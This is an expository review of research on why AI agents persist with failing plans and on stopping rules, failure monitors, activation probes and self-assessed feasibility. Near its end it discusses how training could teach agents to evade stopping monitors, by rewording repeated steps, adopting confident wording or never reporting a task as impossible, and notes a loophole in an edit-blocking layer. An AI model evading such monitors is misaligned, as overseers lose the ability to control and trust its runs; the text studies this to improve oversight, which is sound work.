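An agent's own explanation of a failed run is weak evidence of why it persisted. An agent that blames its commitment to the path it chose may be right, but it has little to go on beyond the text of the record. It could explain someone else's run just as plausibly, and its training data include many stories about people who could not give up a failing project. The wording of the question may also suggest the answer. One check would be to give the same record to a model that took no part in the run. If that model offered the same explanation, the agent's answer would not show that it had any special knowledge of why it carried on.

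## Explanations of why agents persist

The invoice agent could have kept editing the rounding function because it was copying its earlier edits, or because its training had never rewarded it for stopping. It may have had no other theory of the bug, or have picked up the human reluctance to waste effort. Another edit may also have seemed worth trying because it would take little effort. The record of the run would look much the same in each case, but the explanations predict different results when researchers change the history, the tools or the instructions.

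### Copying from context

A language model predicts each token from the text before it, so it is good at continuing patterns. Given a few worked examples in a prompt, it answers the next question in the same style. An agent's history is also a series of examples. After ten edits to a rounding function, the most likely next action is an eleventh edit, whether or not the first ten worked. If this is why agents persist, persistence should depend on how many similar actions are in the history, and removing them should make the agent more likely to change its approach.

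Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for signs of copying in a model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next. While writing a response, the model gave unusual weight to tokens at the same position in its own earlier responses, as if copying them. As the history grew, attention to those responses increased, while attention to the environment's messages stayed about the same.

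They also cut the history back to its latest round whenever it reached 12 rounds. Across eight simulated environments, Qwen3-8B averaged 68.9 points with this method and 54.4 with its full history. GPT-4o-mini gained less, rising from 64.6 to 71.1, and did worse in two of the eight environments. The cuts removed old observations and mistaken conclusions as well as actions to copy, so less copying cannot be assumed to explain the whole gain.

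Another sign of copying would be a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain a choice is. If an agent takes action *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy of its choice in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

If an agent chooses between two actions with a probability of 50% each, the entropy of its choice is 1 bit. At 90% and 10% the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at 99% and 1% it is 0.08 bits. If each repetition of an action makes the next more likely, entropy should fall during a run.

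In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents long tasks in which they had to discover hidden rules, such as how an alien organism inherits its traits. The median entropy of GLM-4.5's tokens fell during runs in all three environments, then rose near the end, when the model wrote its final answer. Luo and colleagues take the fall as a sign of "in-context locking", in which an agent gets stuck on early assumptions and habits.

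But entropy should also fall when an agent is learning the rules. Token entropy also differs from action entropy. Once a tool's name and format have appeared several times, most of the next call is predictable, even if the one number that matters is still uncertain. And a predictable agent doesn't necessarily persist. DeepSeek-V3 averaged about 12 tool calls on the genetics task when it could choose when to finish, compared with 71 when the number of experiments was fixed, and its score was no worse.

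In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) tested GPT-4o on a simulated lockbox, a puzzle with four moving parts that block one another in a hidden pattern. GPT-4o chose a part to move and then read a report of the outcome. The researchers made between 0% and 60% of the reports false, while the box behaved normally.

GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 7 of 30 attempts when the reports were accurate and in about 20 of 30 when 40% of them were false. Loops, defined as any series of three or more actions that appears at least twice in an attempt, were also rarest when 40% of the reports were false. They occurred in about 80% of attempts with accurate reports, and the rate was about 26% lower at the 40% setting.

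When a part will not move, the box stays the same, so an accurate report repeats the previous description, and the agent tends to repeat its action. A false report breaks this pattern. This fits copying, but an agent that believed the false report would also have good reason to try something else, because it would think something had changed. Solved attempts are also shorter, which leaves less time for loops. Zenkri and Brock call loops only a candidate mechanism, and GPT-4o is an old model.

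The strongest evidence against copying as a complete explanation comes from *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The study compared two versions of 300 histories from Qwen3-8B's runs, one with the record of the last completed tool call and its result, and one without. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. If the record were only an example to copy, removing it should have made repetition less likely.

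*Feedback That Backfires* found that seeing the wording of a failed call made small models more likely to write it again. The two results are compatible if a record of past calls both supplies words to copy and shows which work is finished. The second effect would be stronger after a call that succeeded than after one that left the work undone. Clearing an agent's history can therefore either stop it from repeating a failed call or make it redo finished work.

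### Training that rewards finished tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a solved task scores 1 and any other outcome scores 0. An agent that is stuck at step 12 and stops to explain the problem scores 0. If it continues for another 28 steps with a 2% chance of success, its expected score is 0.02, so training favors continuing. Subtracting 0.001 per step would reverse the comparison, because the 28 extra steps would lower the score by 0.028.

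This explanation predicts that persistence varies with how developers score training runs, regardless of who did the earlier work or how much there was. Giving agents credit for justified stops during training should therefore reduce persistence. The effect of the help tool in ImpasseBench fits this prediction, although that experiment did not change how the agents were trained.

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early study of how reinforcement learning affects agents, found a different kind of repetition, which developed over the course of training. The researchers trained small Qwen models on simple games. Early in training, the models reasoned about a game in varied ways. Later they wrote almost the same reasoning every time, and their results eventually collapsed, a pattern the researchers call an "Echo Trap". In one game, the attempts became alike well before performance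 collapsed. The variation in reward fell sharply at training step 40, but the average reward did not collapse until step 90. Each run lasted at most five turns, so the agents had little opportunity to persist with a failing plan.

*EvoTrainer* (2026) reports that a small coding agent's average run grew from 36–37 turns to 76.3 during training. The number of runs caught by a filter for degenerate runs also rose, from 23 to 194. The filter flags runs that exceed 60 turns without earning any reward and runs that fail without editing the code. Meanwhile, the agent's validation score improved from 29.71% to 33.28%, so a developer who watched only the score would have seen progress. We would expect this pattern if the reward did not penalize long failures for their length. But the extra turns may also have produced some of the extra successes.

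*DeLoop* tests whether different training can remove repetition. Chen and colleagues define a loop as a tool call that exactly repeats an earlier call and gets the same result. When an agent looped during a run, they paired the repeated call with the agent's first later action that was different and did not loop. They then trained the model to prefer the later action in the situation where it had looped. The method does not require knowing whether the run succeeded, and 8,000 such pairs were enough for Qwen3-8B.

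The main tests used CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, with the history summarised whenever it grew too long.

| Model | Runs with a loop, before and after training | Tasks solved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% |

The agent itself had produced every good example, so it could already take the better action and only had to take it sooner. When a program blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result, in 71.3% of tasks Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the program. Training reduced this to 13.6%.

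For Qwen3-8B, the loops seem to have been mostly a symptom of failure. Before training, 85% of its runs with loops failed, compared with 68% of those without. If loops caused that whole gap, reducing them to 6.1% of runs should have raised the success rate to about 31%, but the rate barely changed. The larger model solved more tasks after training, perhaps because it could more often use the steps it saved.

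Training also cut Qwen3-8B's average run from 15 steps to 4.67. Only about four of the original 15 steps were repeated calls, so the training must have shortened runs in other ways too. Some of the shorter runs may have ended too soon.

These results show that training can remove most exact repetition, but they do not show that training caused the repetition. When Chen and colleagues instead taught the model to prefer actions from successful runs, loops fell to 34.7%, so rewarding success also reduced repetition, though much less than targeting it directly. DeLoop also does not address an important kind of persistence. An agent that makes thirty different edits to the wrong function never repeats a call, so it supplies no bad examples for training.

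### A wrong theory, or no other theory

A false diagnosis, such as the invoice agent's belief about the rounding function, can by itself keep an agent on a failing plan. The agent may not realise that its theory is wrong, or it may know this but have no alternative. In either case, a correct diagnosis should end the persistence, while permission to stop should have little effect on an agent that thinks it is making progress. This explanation fits the behaviour of the models that completed every lights task once they knew the rules.

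Luchins showed in 1942 that people who have solved several problems by one method keep using it when a simpler one would work, a related problem that psychologists call mental set, or the Einstellung effect. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) looked for a similar effect in three models by giving them worked examples before mathematical problems. The examples improved accuracy and did not change the number of steps the models took. The paper still interprets the results as signs of mental set, because the models needed several steps for problems that people can solve in one. This is weak evidence, since the clearest sign of mental set would be worse performance after the examples.

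In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a case where experience made performance worse. An agent first completed a task with a simple online service, such as scheduling an event with two guests. The service then changed one detail without notice, for example renaming the field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". If the agent used the old name, the service accepted the request but stored an event with no participants.

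In one set of tests, the documentation did not fully explain what values meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. Agents with no experience of the service succeeded in 63% of these tasks, compared with 100% for those with experience of the current version and 23% for those with experience of the old version. In other tests, the tool's description listed the new field names, but agents with outdated experience still succeeded in only 49%. One wrote, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

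These agents had received confirmation from the service that their requests were accepted, so they were not persisting after failure. The experiment measured whether agents check that old knowledge still applies. Experienced agents looked at the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, whereas new agents did so in at least 70% of the runs where they needed it. When agents used the old form and then checked what the service had stored, they corrected the mistake in 94 of 97 runs, so most of the failures came from not checking.

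In another version, the service returned the stored event or task after every request, and success rose from 45% to 79%. But in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a result that showed the mistake and did not try again.

Copying could also explain much of this. Success with outdated experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten, as we would expect if each task added another example to copy. Agents also copied good habits. After a history written by the researchers in which the agent checked its work, it checked its next task 84% of the time, compared with 30% after a history of its own. Xu and colleagues note that the behavior resembles the Einstellung effect but do not claim that the two have the same cause. A closer test of persistence would let the agent see the old method fail. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) comes nearer to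 this by giving agents many equivalent tools and changing which ones work without telling them.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether agents persist because they misread the evidence. Their agents had eight actions to answer a question using a search tool. In some runs, the tool returned only paragraphs about other subjects. The researchers used a separate copy of the conversation to ask each agent whether the latest result was useful. The agents judged a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the time and otherwise usually kept searching until their actions ran out. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 questions at that point, although it got 114 right when forced to answer.

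An agent might still expect a better query to work, so the researchers also asked three smaller models to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. These beliefs did not explain the behaviour either. Llama-3.1-8B judged answering the better choice at 595 points but answered at only 32 of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 2,443 and 267. The estimates may not reflect what drives the models' actions, since asking a question in a copy of the conversation can prompt thoughts that the agent would not otherwise have had. But they suggest that a failure to recognise bad results does not fully explain persistence.

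Some models seem to persist partly because they have no alternative. When Zhang and colleagues added a slower backup search tool, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to it after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action, so adding an alternative may not work for every agent.

### Human reasoning about sunk costs

Language models learn from human writing, in which many people explain that they have come too far to stop. To predict such writing well, a model has to learn when people reason this way, and a long record of effort is an obvious cue. The model could then act as though past effort were a reason to continue, without ever stating that reason.

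The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from Jev, whose probability of investing rose with past spending even though its choices did not change. Records of dead ends kept some search agents from switching, which could reflect a stronger form of the same tendency. The null results from stories about hopeless projects do not rule this out.

If the bias is inherited, larger investments should produce more persistence even when the evidence and the remaining work stay the same. Tests so far give this prediction little support. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, the number of fruitless steps had a strong effect on persistence only for Qwen3-Next. The lack of an ownership effect in that study is evidence mainly against self-justification.

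In Zhang and colleagues' results, the smaller agents became one or two percentage points less likely to answer with each further useless result. This is consistent with sunk-cost reasoning, since the agents could be growing more reluctant to waste the effort already spent. Selection could also produce the pattern, because the agents most inclined to answer have already done so. The agents may also be copying the earlier searches in their history, which become more numerous as they continue.

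Nothing described above requires an inherited bias. The agents in *Experience Rot* tended to write that they already knew how a tool worked, and did not mention the effort they had put in. Exact repetition of a tool call is also hard to explain as an attempt to protect earlier effort. An inherited bias may still contribute to persistence, particularly in tasks that mention money or waste, but no experiment on working agents has yet isolated its effect.

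### When trying again is reasonable

Some persistence needs no psychological explanation, because tools fail temporarily and retrying often takes little time or compute. About 30% of the repeated calls that Qwen3-8B made before its DeLoop training returned something new, so repeating a call was not always a mistake. An agent that persists for this reason should continue longer when tools often recover and stop sooner when each step takes a lot of time or compute, and its decision should not depend on who made the earlier attempts.

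The right choice can change suddenly, as it does with Zhang and colleagues' search tool. In one type of run, the tool never worked. In three others, it recovered after one, two or three failures. If an agent knows these four possibilities and considers them equally likely, the next search has a one-in-four chance of working after one failure. Each further failure rules out one possibility, so the chance rises to one in three after two failures and one in two after three. After a fourth failure, the only remaining possibility is that the tool never works, so the chance drops to zero.

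This differs from the repair in the first section, where each failure made the next try less promising. Here each of the first three failures gives the agent more reason to continue, but after the fourth it has none. Real agents don't know the possible recovery times, and a working search tool can also return useless results for a bad query, so waiting slightly longer would be sensible.

The agents in the experiment waited too long to answer, even if searching cost nothing. After five useless results, the smaller models would have been right 15–17% of the time if they had answered from memory, but they were right at most 7% of the time when they kept searching. The original prompt left out the limit on actions and the rule that unanswered questions counted as wrong, which might have made searching seem safer. When the researchers added this information and a price for each search, the three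 smallest models still tended to answer only at the deadline.

Claude Sonnet 5 came closer to reasonable persistence. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if it had started failing at the third result. It was the only model that responded to the evidence in this way without further instructions.

An agent should stop retrying when another attempt can't succeed or teach it anything, or when another option is a better use of the same resources. Several attempts may therefore be justified if each uses a new query or a different repair, but repeating an identical attempt rarely is.

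### What each explanation predicts

Several causes can operate in the same run. An agent may begin with a mistaken theory, copy its own earlier edits, and continue because nothing in its training favoured stopping. Experiments that change one factor at a time can still show which cause matters most. The last row of the table gives the results so far, though they come from different models and tasks.

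| Explanation | Does it matter whose work it was? | Does the amount spent matter? | Does clearing the history help? | Does permission to stop help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from context | No, if the wording is the same | Only through the number of actions to copy | Yes, if it removes those actions | Little |
| Training that rewards finished tasks | No | No | Little | Yes, if the agent treats stopping as a success |
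| Wrong theory, or no other theory | No | No | Yes, unless the agent forms the same theory again | Little |
| Inherited human bias | Yes for self-justification, no for avoidance of waste | Yes | Yes, if it removes signs of past effort | Perhaps, if stopping seems less like a failure |
| Reasonable persistence | No | Only as evidence about the prospects | No, because it removes evidence | Only if it makes stopping more valuable |
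| **Results so far** | No detected effect on switching in search agents | A strong effect only in Qwen3-Next | Better average scores in eight environments, but more repeats when a completed call disappears | A large effect in some models and almost none in others |

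## Stopping rules and early termination for agents

A scaffold can end a run without the agent's agreement, so developers can stop an agent without knowing why it persists. Deciding when to stop it is harder, because a rule that acts late saves little, but one that acts early causes false aborts, stopping runs that would have succeeded.

### Step caps and repetition detectors

The simplest rule caps the number of steps. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists five popular agent toolkits that offer a cap or a similar limit. One of them, LangChain, warns that switching off the cap may cause infinite loops. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the typical cap at 20–50 steps and also recommends limits on tokens, time or money.

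Like the mental budgets that Heath described, a cap depends on how much the agent has already done, regardless of how much work remains. It can therefore end a run one step before it succeeds. Developers can avoid this by setting the cap above the longest successful run they have seen, but a stuck agent then wastes many steps before reaching it. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, Vats (2026) set a cap of 60 steps for an agent that averaged about 13, because successful trial runs had taken up to 52.

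Repetition detectors can act sooner. The one in OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, is on by default and can halt a run. It flags an agent when the same action returns the same observation four times or produces an error three times. It also flags agents that alternate between two actions for six cycles, send three messages in a row without progress, or repeatedly overflow their context window.

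It makes sense to compare results as well as actions, because a repeated call can return something new. But an agent that keeps trying variations of the same wrong repair, like the invoice agent, never triggers these rules. In ImpasseBench, when the sandbox was lost early, a repetition detector would have caught much of Kimi K2.5's behaviour but little of Claude Haiku 4.5's, although Haiku continued just as long. OpenHands also compares the reasoning that accompanies each action, so it may not count a repeated command as a repeat if the reasoning is worded differently.

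Another option is to check for a lack of progress. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests stopping when the same error message appears several times in a row, or when a score such as the share of tests passed stops improving. Either rule would stop the invoice agent, because its total never changed. But either could also stop an agent that is sensibly checking files one by one for a bug, because the test result stays the same until it reaches the right file.

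### What a false abort costs

A detector that predicts failure could stop a failing agent even if the agent never repeats itself. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 equally long runs, of which 400 would succeed. At the halfway point, a detector stops 70% of the failures (420 runs) and 4% of the successes (16 runs). Stopping these 436 runs halfway saves the compute of 218 full runs, or 21.8% of the total. Successes fall from 400 to 384, and the compute used per success falls from 2.5 full runs (1,000/400) to about 2.04 (782/384).

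Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give the general condition. Let *g* be the share of compute that stopping saves, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the original compute, and *r* the share of successes lost to false aborts. The new cost per success, divided by the old one, is

(1 − *g* + *m*)/(1 − *r*).

Stopping therefore reduces the compute used per success only if *g* > *m* + *r*. In the example, *g* is 0.218 and *r* is 0.04, so monitoring must use less than 17.8% of the original compute for stopping to help. Changing one assumption at a time shows how easily the saving can disappear.

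| Change to the example | Runs per success without the detector | Runs per success with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 2.04 |
| The detector acts with only 5% of the run left | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| It stops 28% of successes | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Monitoring uses 20% of the original compute | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| 95% of runs would succeed anyway | 1.053 | 1.056 |

If only one value in the original example changes, the detector breaks even when it acts with about 9% of the run left, when it stops about 26% of the runs that would have succeeded, or when about 94% of runs would succeed without it. Early stopping is therefore most useful for agents that often fail.

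Early termination can reduce the compute used per success and still not be worthwhile. Using the detector loses 16 successes and saves the compute of 218 runs, or about 13.6 runs per lost success. If equally promising tasks are waiting, the saved compute would produce about 107 further successes, far more than the 16 lost. If no other tasks are waiting and a success is worth more than the compute of 13.6 runs, it is better to let every run finish.

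### Predicting failure from activations

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, to predict whether a run would fail. They trained linear probes on the activations at the end of each action. A linear probe turns a weighted sum of the activations into a failure score. A probe scored the run after each of the first six rounds, and the run ended if any score passed that round's threshold.

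The experiments used three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on two tasks. In TextCraft the agent builds an item by following recipes, and in WebShop it buys a product that matches a request. One measure of a probe is how often it gives a randomly chosen failing run a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would score 50%. After the first round, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft scored 86%. The probe for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop scored only 59% after the first round but about 90% by the third. For Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop, the probe did little better than guessing in the first two rounds.

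Ruan and colleagues set the thresholds to keep a chosen share of successful runs, called recall. This is difficult with six checks, because a successful run has to pass them all. Two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs will together pass 98% if they reject the same runs, but only 96% if they reject different ones. The researchers therefore tried 46,656 combinations of settings on a separate set of runs and chose the one that saved the most while meeting the overall target.

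| Task | Model | Tokens saved at 90% recall | Tokens saved at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% |

At 90% recall, early termination loses one success in ten. If running the probes adds no cost, the formula above gives a 16% to 56% reduction in cost per success.

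A probe that works after the first round may be detecting that the agent has misunderstood the task or that the task is too hard for it. It is probably not detecting persistence with a failing plan, since the agent has barely begun one. If the agent has misunderstood the task or can't do it, stopping still saves compute, but the user may then need a clearer request or a stronger model rather than a new plan.

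The activations contained information that simple behavioural signs did not. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop at 95% recall, the probes saved 41.6% of tokens, compared with 9.9% for a predictor based on features such as the number of past error messages and the length of the text. A more sophisticated analysis of the text might do better than 9.9%.

Guaranteeing very high recall also takes a lot of data. To certify with 95% confidence that the checks keep 99% of successes, developers must test them on at least 299 successful runs, even if the checks stop none of them. Ruan and colleagues calculated the savings by replaying recorded runs. They did not test whether spending the saved tokens on new attempts would solve more tasks, or whether the probes work on a different kind of task without recalibration.

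### A monitor trained on finished runs

Users of closed models normally cannot read the models' activations, but the StopLoss monitor needs only the text of the run. To build it, Liang and colleagues trained language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on excerpts from coding runs by GPT models. They labelled every excerpt from a failed run "abort", even though the agent might still have recovered at that point. They did not change the coding agent.

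At step 5 and every third step after that, the monitor reads the agent's three most recent actions and results and estimates the probability that "abort" is the right label. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the run ends. Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would stop at most about 5% of the successful runs in a calibration set. They then replayed recorded runs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and from part of the harder SWE-bench Pro. The table shows their main version, which averages the scores of five trained monitors.

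| Benchmark and agent | Change in cost per success | Successes kept | Failures stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% |

On Verified, the monitor rarely stopped a run. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it stopped six of 119 failing runs and three of 306 successful ones, so the whole saving came from nine runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it stopped no runs.

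The result for GPT-5.6 Luna on Pro looks much better but is more troubling, because most of the runs that the monitor stopped would have succeeded. The percentages correspond to 30 failures stopped and 40 successes lost. The cost per success still fell because the stopped runs were expensive, and ending them saved about 45% of the total cost. This cannot happen in the 1,000-run example, where every run is equally long. In practice, a monitor can lower the cost per success by stopping runs on hard tasks that the agent would have solved, which users who need those tasks done will not see as an improvement.

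A threshold that stops few successful runs on one set of tasks can stop many on another. The same threshold stopped 1.0% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successes on Verified and 27.8% on Pro. Successful runs on Pro were longer, so the monitor checked them more often and had more chances to stop them by mistake. Liang and colleagues suggest this as one plausible cause of the difference, along with a shift in the scores.

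Larger monitor models were often better at recognising failing runs but were too expensive. On Verified, Claude Opus 5 ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs by risk better than any other monitor did. Acting on its judgements avoided 16.0% of the original cost, but producing them added 44.9%, so the cost per success rose by 34.7%.

### Asking the agent whether it can still finish

The agent could also judge its own prospects. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let five models complete tasks, then replayed each record and asked the same model at every turn how much more of its budget it would need. The model could give a range or answer "impossible". The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, answering questions that required searching, repairing software, and running a simulated warehouse.

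The models were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and task, they underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, after using 60% of the budget, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time, and this share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Models that solved more tasks were only slightly better at judging which tasks they could finish.

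Even so, Lin and colleagues found that stopping each replayed run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved between 28% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens in failed runs. They report that the rule would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. It can save this much despite the models' optimism because one pessimistic answer is enough to end a run, however many optimistic ones surround it.

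That also makes the rule fragile. GPT-5.2 Instant's published false-abort rate of 6.6% is the share of answers during successful runs that were wrongly "impossible", not the share of successful runs stopped. If each answer had an independent 6.6% chance of being wrong, an otherwise successful run with ten questions would have about a 50% chance of being stopped. Wrong answers probably cluster in a few runs, so the real chance should be much smaller, but the per-answer rate still understates the risk to a long run.

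The savings were largest in the warehouse and software tasks and close to zero in the search tasks, where runs were short. The warehouse task had no natural definition of failure, so Lin and colleagues set targets that made half of the cases impossible. The savings don't count the tokens an agent would need to answer the question at every turn, and the researchers have not tested the rule on live runs.

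Lin and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's yes-or-no judgements on the box puzzles from 25.5% to about 90% by training it on supervised examples. Reinforcement learning without those examples failed, and some of the resulting models answered "impossible" every time.

The "impossible" rule could help agents that do not act on their own estimates, like the small models in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, because the scaffold acts on the estimates for them. The rule cannot help when the estimates are wrong, as they usually were until late in these runs.

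### When advice raises the cost

A monitor can advise the agent instead of stopping it. Vats tested this on terminal tasks, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the agent and Jev, the decision model that Imperatrice and colleagues studied, as the monitor. The scaffold consulted Jev after repeated failures, after repeated commands or results, at every tenth step, and whenever the agent tried to finish. Jev could let the agent continue or finish, abandon the run, or tell the agent to investigate, recover or verify its work.

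Vats compared Jev with fixed rules, a small language model, no controller, and a placebo that chose at random with the same frequencies as Jev in earlier trials. Each version made 63 attempts at the same 21 tasks. The cost column gives each version's cost relative to the agent on its own.

| Controller | Tasks passed | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Jev | 73.0% | +19% |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | +24% |
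| Small language model | 76.2% | +47% |
| Placebo | 71.4% | −2% |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant, and with 21 tasks the study could easily have missed a real change of several points. The rise in cost is more certain. Jev itself used only about 0.1% of the money, so the increase came from what the agent did after receiving its advice. The placebo intervened in the same situations without raising costs, which suggests that the content of the advice caused the increase, not the interruptions.

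Jev's judgements did help predict which runs would pass. When the agent tried to finish, the pass rate was 96% for runs that Jev considered more likely than not to be complete, and 79% for the rest. But Jev was much too pessimistic. On average, it put the probability that the work was complete at 50%, while 87% of those runs passed, so it mostly prompted the agent to check work that was already correct.

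*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) describes the same problem more generally. An intervention can rescue a failing run or spoil a good one, and in one set of paired runs it rescued 7 and spoiled 11. The paper estimates that interventions help only if the agent would otherwise fail more than about 74% of the time. That threshold would follow if an intervention were nearly three times as likely to spoil a good run as to rescue a failing one.

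Vats's experiment provides little evidence about stopping, because no controller abandoned any of the 315 attempts. All 15 attempts at one task continued until they ran out of time or money. The fixed rules would have abandoned an attempt after four failed commands in a row, once the agent had used 40% of its steps, but no attempt met these conditions. Lowering the threshold for Jev's probability of abandoning would probably not have helped much, since that probability barely distinguished failing attempts from successful ones.

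### Requiring evidence before an edit

A rule can also act before the agent commits to a wrong plan. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ECLoop, which blocks an edit or a final submission until the agent has looked at the relevant evidence. A language model reads the bug report and the structure of the code and lists what the agent should examine, such as every function that calls the one it wants to change. A program then checks the agent's record of commands against the list. If something is missing, ECLoop holds the edit and shows the agent what it still has to examine.

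On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ECLoop raised the share solved by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points across two models and two scaffolds, and reduced token use by 1.4% to 12.1%. With GPT-5-mini in the simpler scaffold, the share solved rose from 56.2% to 68.0%. With ECLoop, the agent solved 68 tasks that it had failed without it, and failed nine that it had solved.

Blocking edits while evidence is missing seems to matter. In a smaller test on 100 tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system and 58 when it received the list of missing evidence but could still edit. Self-Refine, which asks the model to review and revise its patch afterwards, slightly lowered success on the full benchmark.

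ECLoop might have helped the invoice agent by making it check how the program calculates the total before editing the rounding function. This is a conjecture, because the study measured whether agents solved tasks, not how long they kept to a wrong diagnosis. An agent can also misread the right evidence.

A similar rule can require evidence before an agent may declare its work complete. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested such a rule and found that it reduced unsupported endings but used an average of 4,653 more tokens per run than the controller it was compared with. The rule addresses premature stopping, and a badly designed version could prolong runs that should end.

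### Rules that agents might learn to avoid

Among executives, a stopping rule worked best when someone else had set it, and MBA students readily continued after narrowly missing the threshold in a rule that nobody enforced. A scaffold can enforce its rule automatically, so the agent has no chance to reinterpret a narrow miss. Vats's advisory messages left the next step to the agent. No study has yet tested the same agents with enforced and optional versions of the same stopping rule, so the comparison with people remains indirect.

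Even an enforced rule can be weak if the agent controls what triggers it. The bank lenders who avoided extra scrutiny did so by leaving a risky borrower's rating unchanged. Similarly, a run under the "impossible" rule continues as long as the agent says the task is feasible. ECLoop has a more direct loophole, because it blocks the same edit at most three times and then lets it through to avoid trapping the agent forever. ECLoop did little harm, and most of it came from edits that got through this way.

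Training can teach an agent to evade a stopping rule even if the agent doesn't intend to. Suppose developers train an agent with a repetition detector switched on, and every stopped run scores zero. Runs in which the agent changes a file name or rewords its reasoning last longer and sometimes succeed, so training reinforces those variations. The agent would then loop just as much but trigger the detector less often. Similarly, training with a text-based monitor could reinforce confident wording, and training with the "impossible" rule could teach the agent never to give that answer. A cap on steps or money is much harder to evade, because a reworded step still counts toward the cap.

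Nobody has tested whether this happens. The studies by Ruan, Liang, Vats and Xu and their colleagues all left the agent unchanged, and Lin and colleagues trained a model to estimate budgets, not to work under the stopping rule. However, the models that learned to answer "impossible" every time show that a poorly designed reward can train a model to give reports that don't depend on its actual chance of success. Probes on activations might be harder to evade than monitors that read text, but nobody has tested these probes on agents trained against them.

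Once a detector ends a run, its developers cannot see whether the agent would have succeeded, so the rate of false aborts could rise unnoticed as the tasks or the agent change. Developers could keep measuring that rate by letting a small random sample of flagged runs continue to the end.

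## Fresh starts and new decision-makers for agents

Ending a run early leaves its task undone. If the task still matters, the developer has to choose what takes it up again and what the successor inherits. A company that replaces a manager changes several things at once, because the newcomer brings a different memory, different judgement and different interests to the same half-built project. With an agent, a developer can make four changes separately:

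- clear the history, so that the model no longer sees the earlier commands, results and reasoning
- reset the files to their state before the agent began
- change the model
- add a reviewer, a second model that reads the record and advises the agent.

In the invoice run, clearing only the history would leave the agent with a half-edited rounding function and no record of the test at step 11. Resetting only the files would restore the function but leave every failed edit in the prompt.

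### A new agent in another agent's files

*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents abandon flawed work that they did not produce. The researchers had three models attempt software tasks and kept the files from 198 attempts that the models submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests. Five other models then tried the same tasks, once from the original files and once from those left by a failed attempt. The researchers did not tell these models about the earlier attempt or give them its history. The experiment therefore made two of the four changes, a new model and a cleared history, but kept the old files.

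Most of the inherited states (165) came from DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. These states looked almost finished, with the median one passing 98.4% of the hidden tests. The table gives the DeepSWE results, and its middle columns cover only the tests that the inherited files failed.

| Agent | Tasks solved, clean start | Tasks solved, inherited files | Those tests passed, clean start | Those tests passed, inherited files | Failed continuations ending with the same tests failing |
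|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 84.1% | 47.7% | 58.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.8% | 39.1% | 72.0% |
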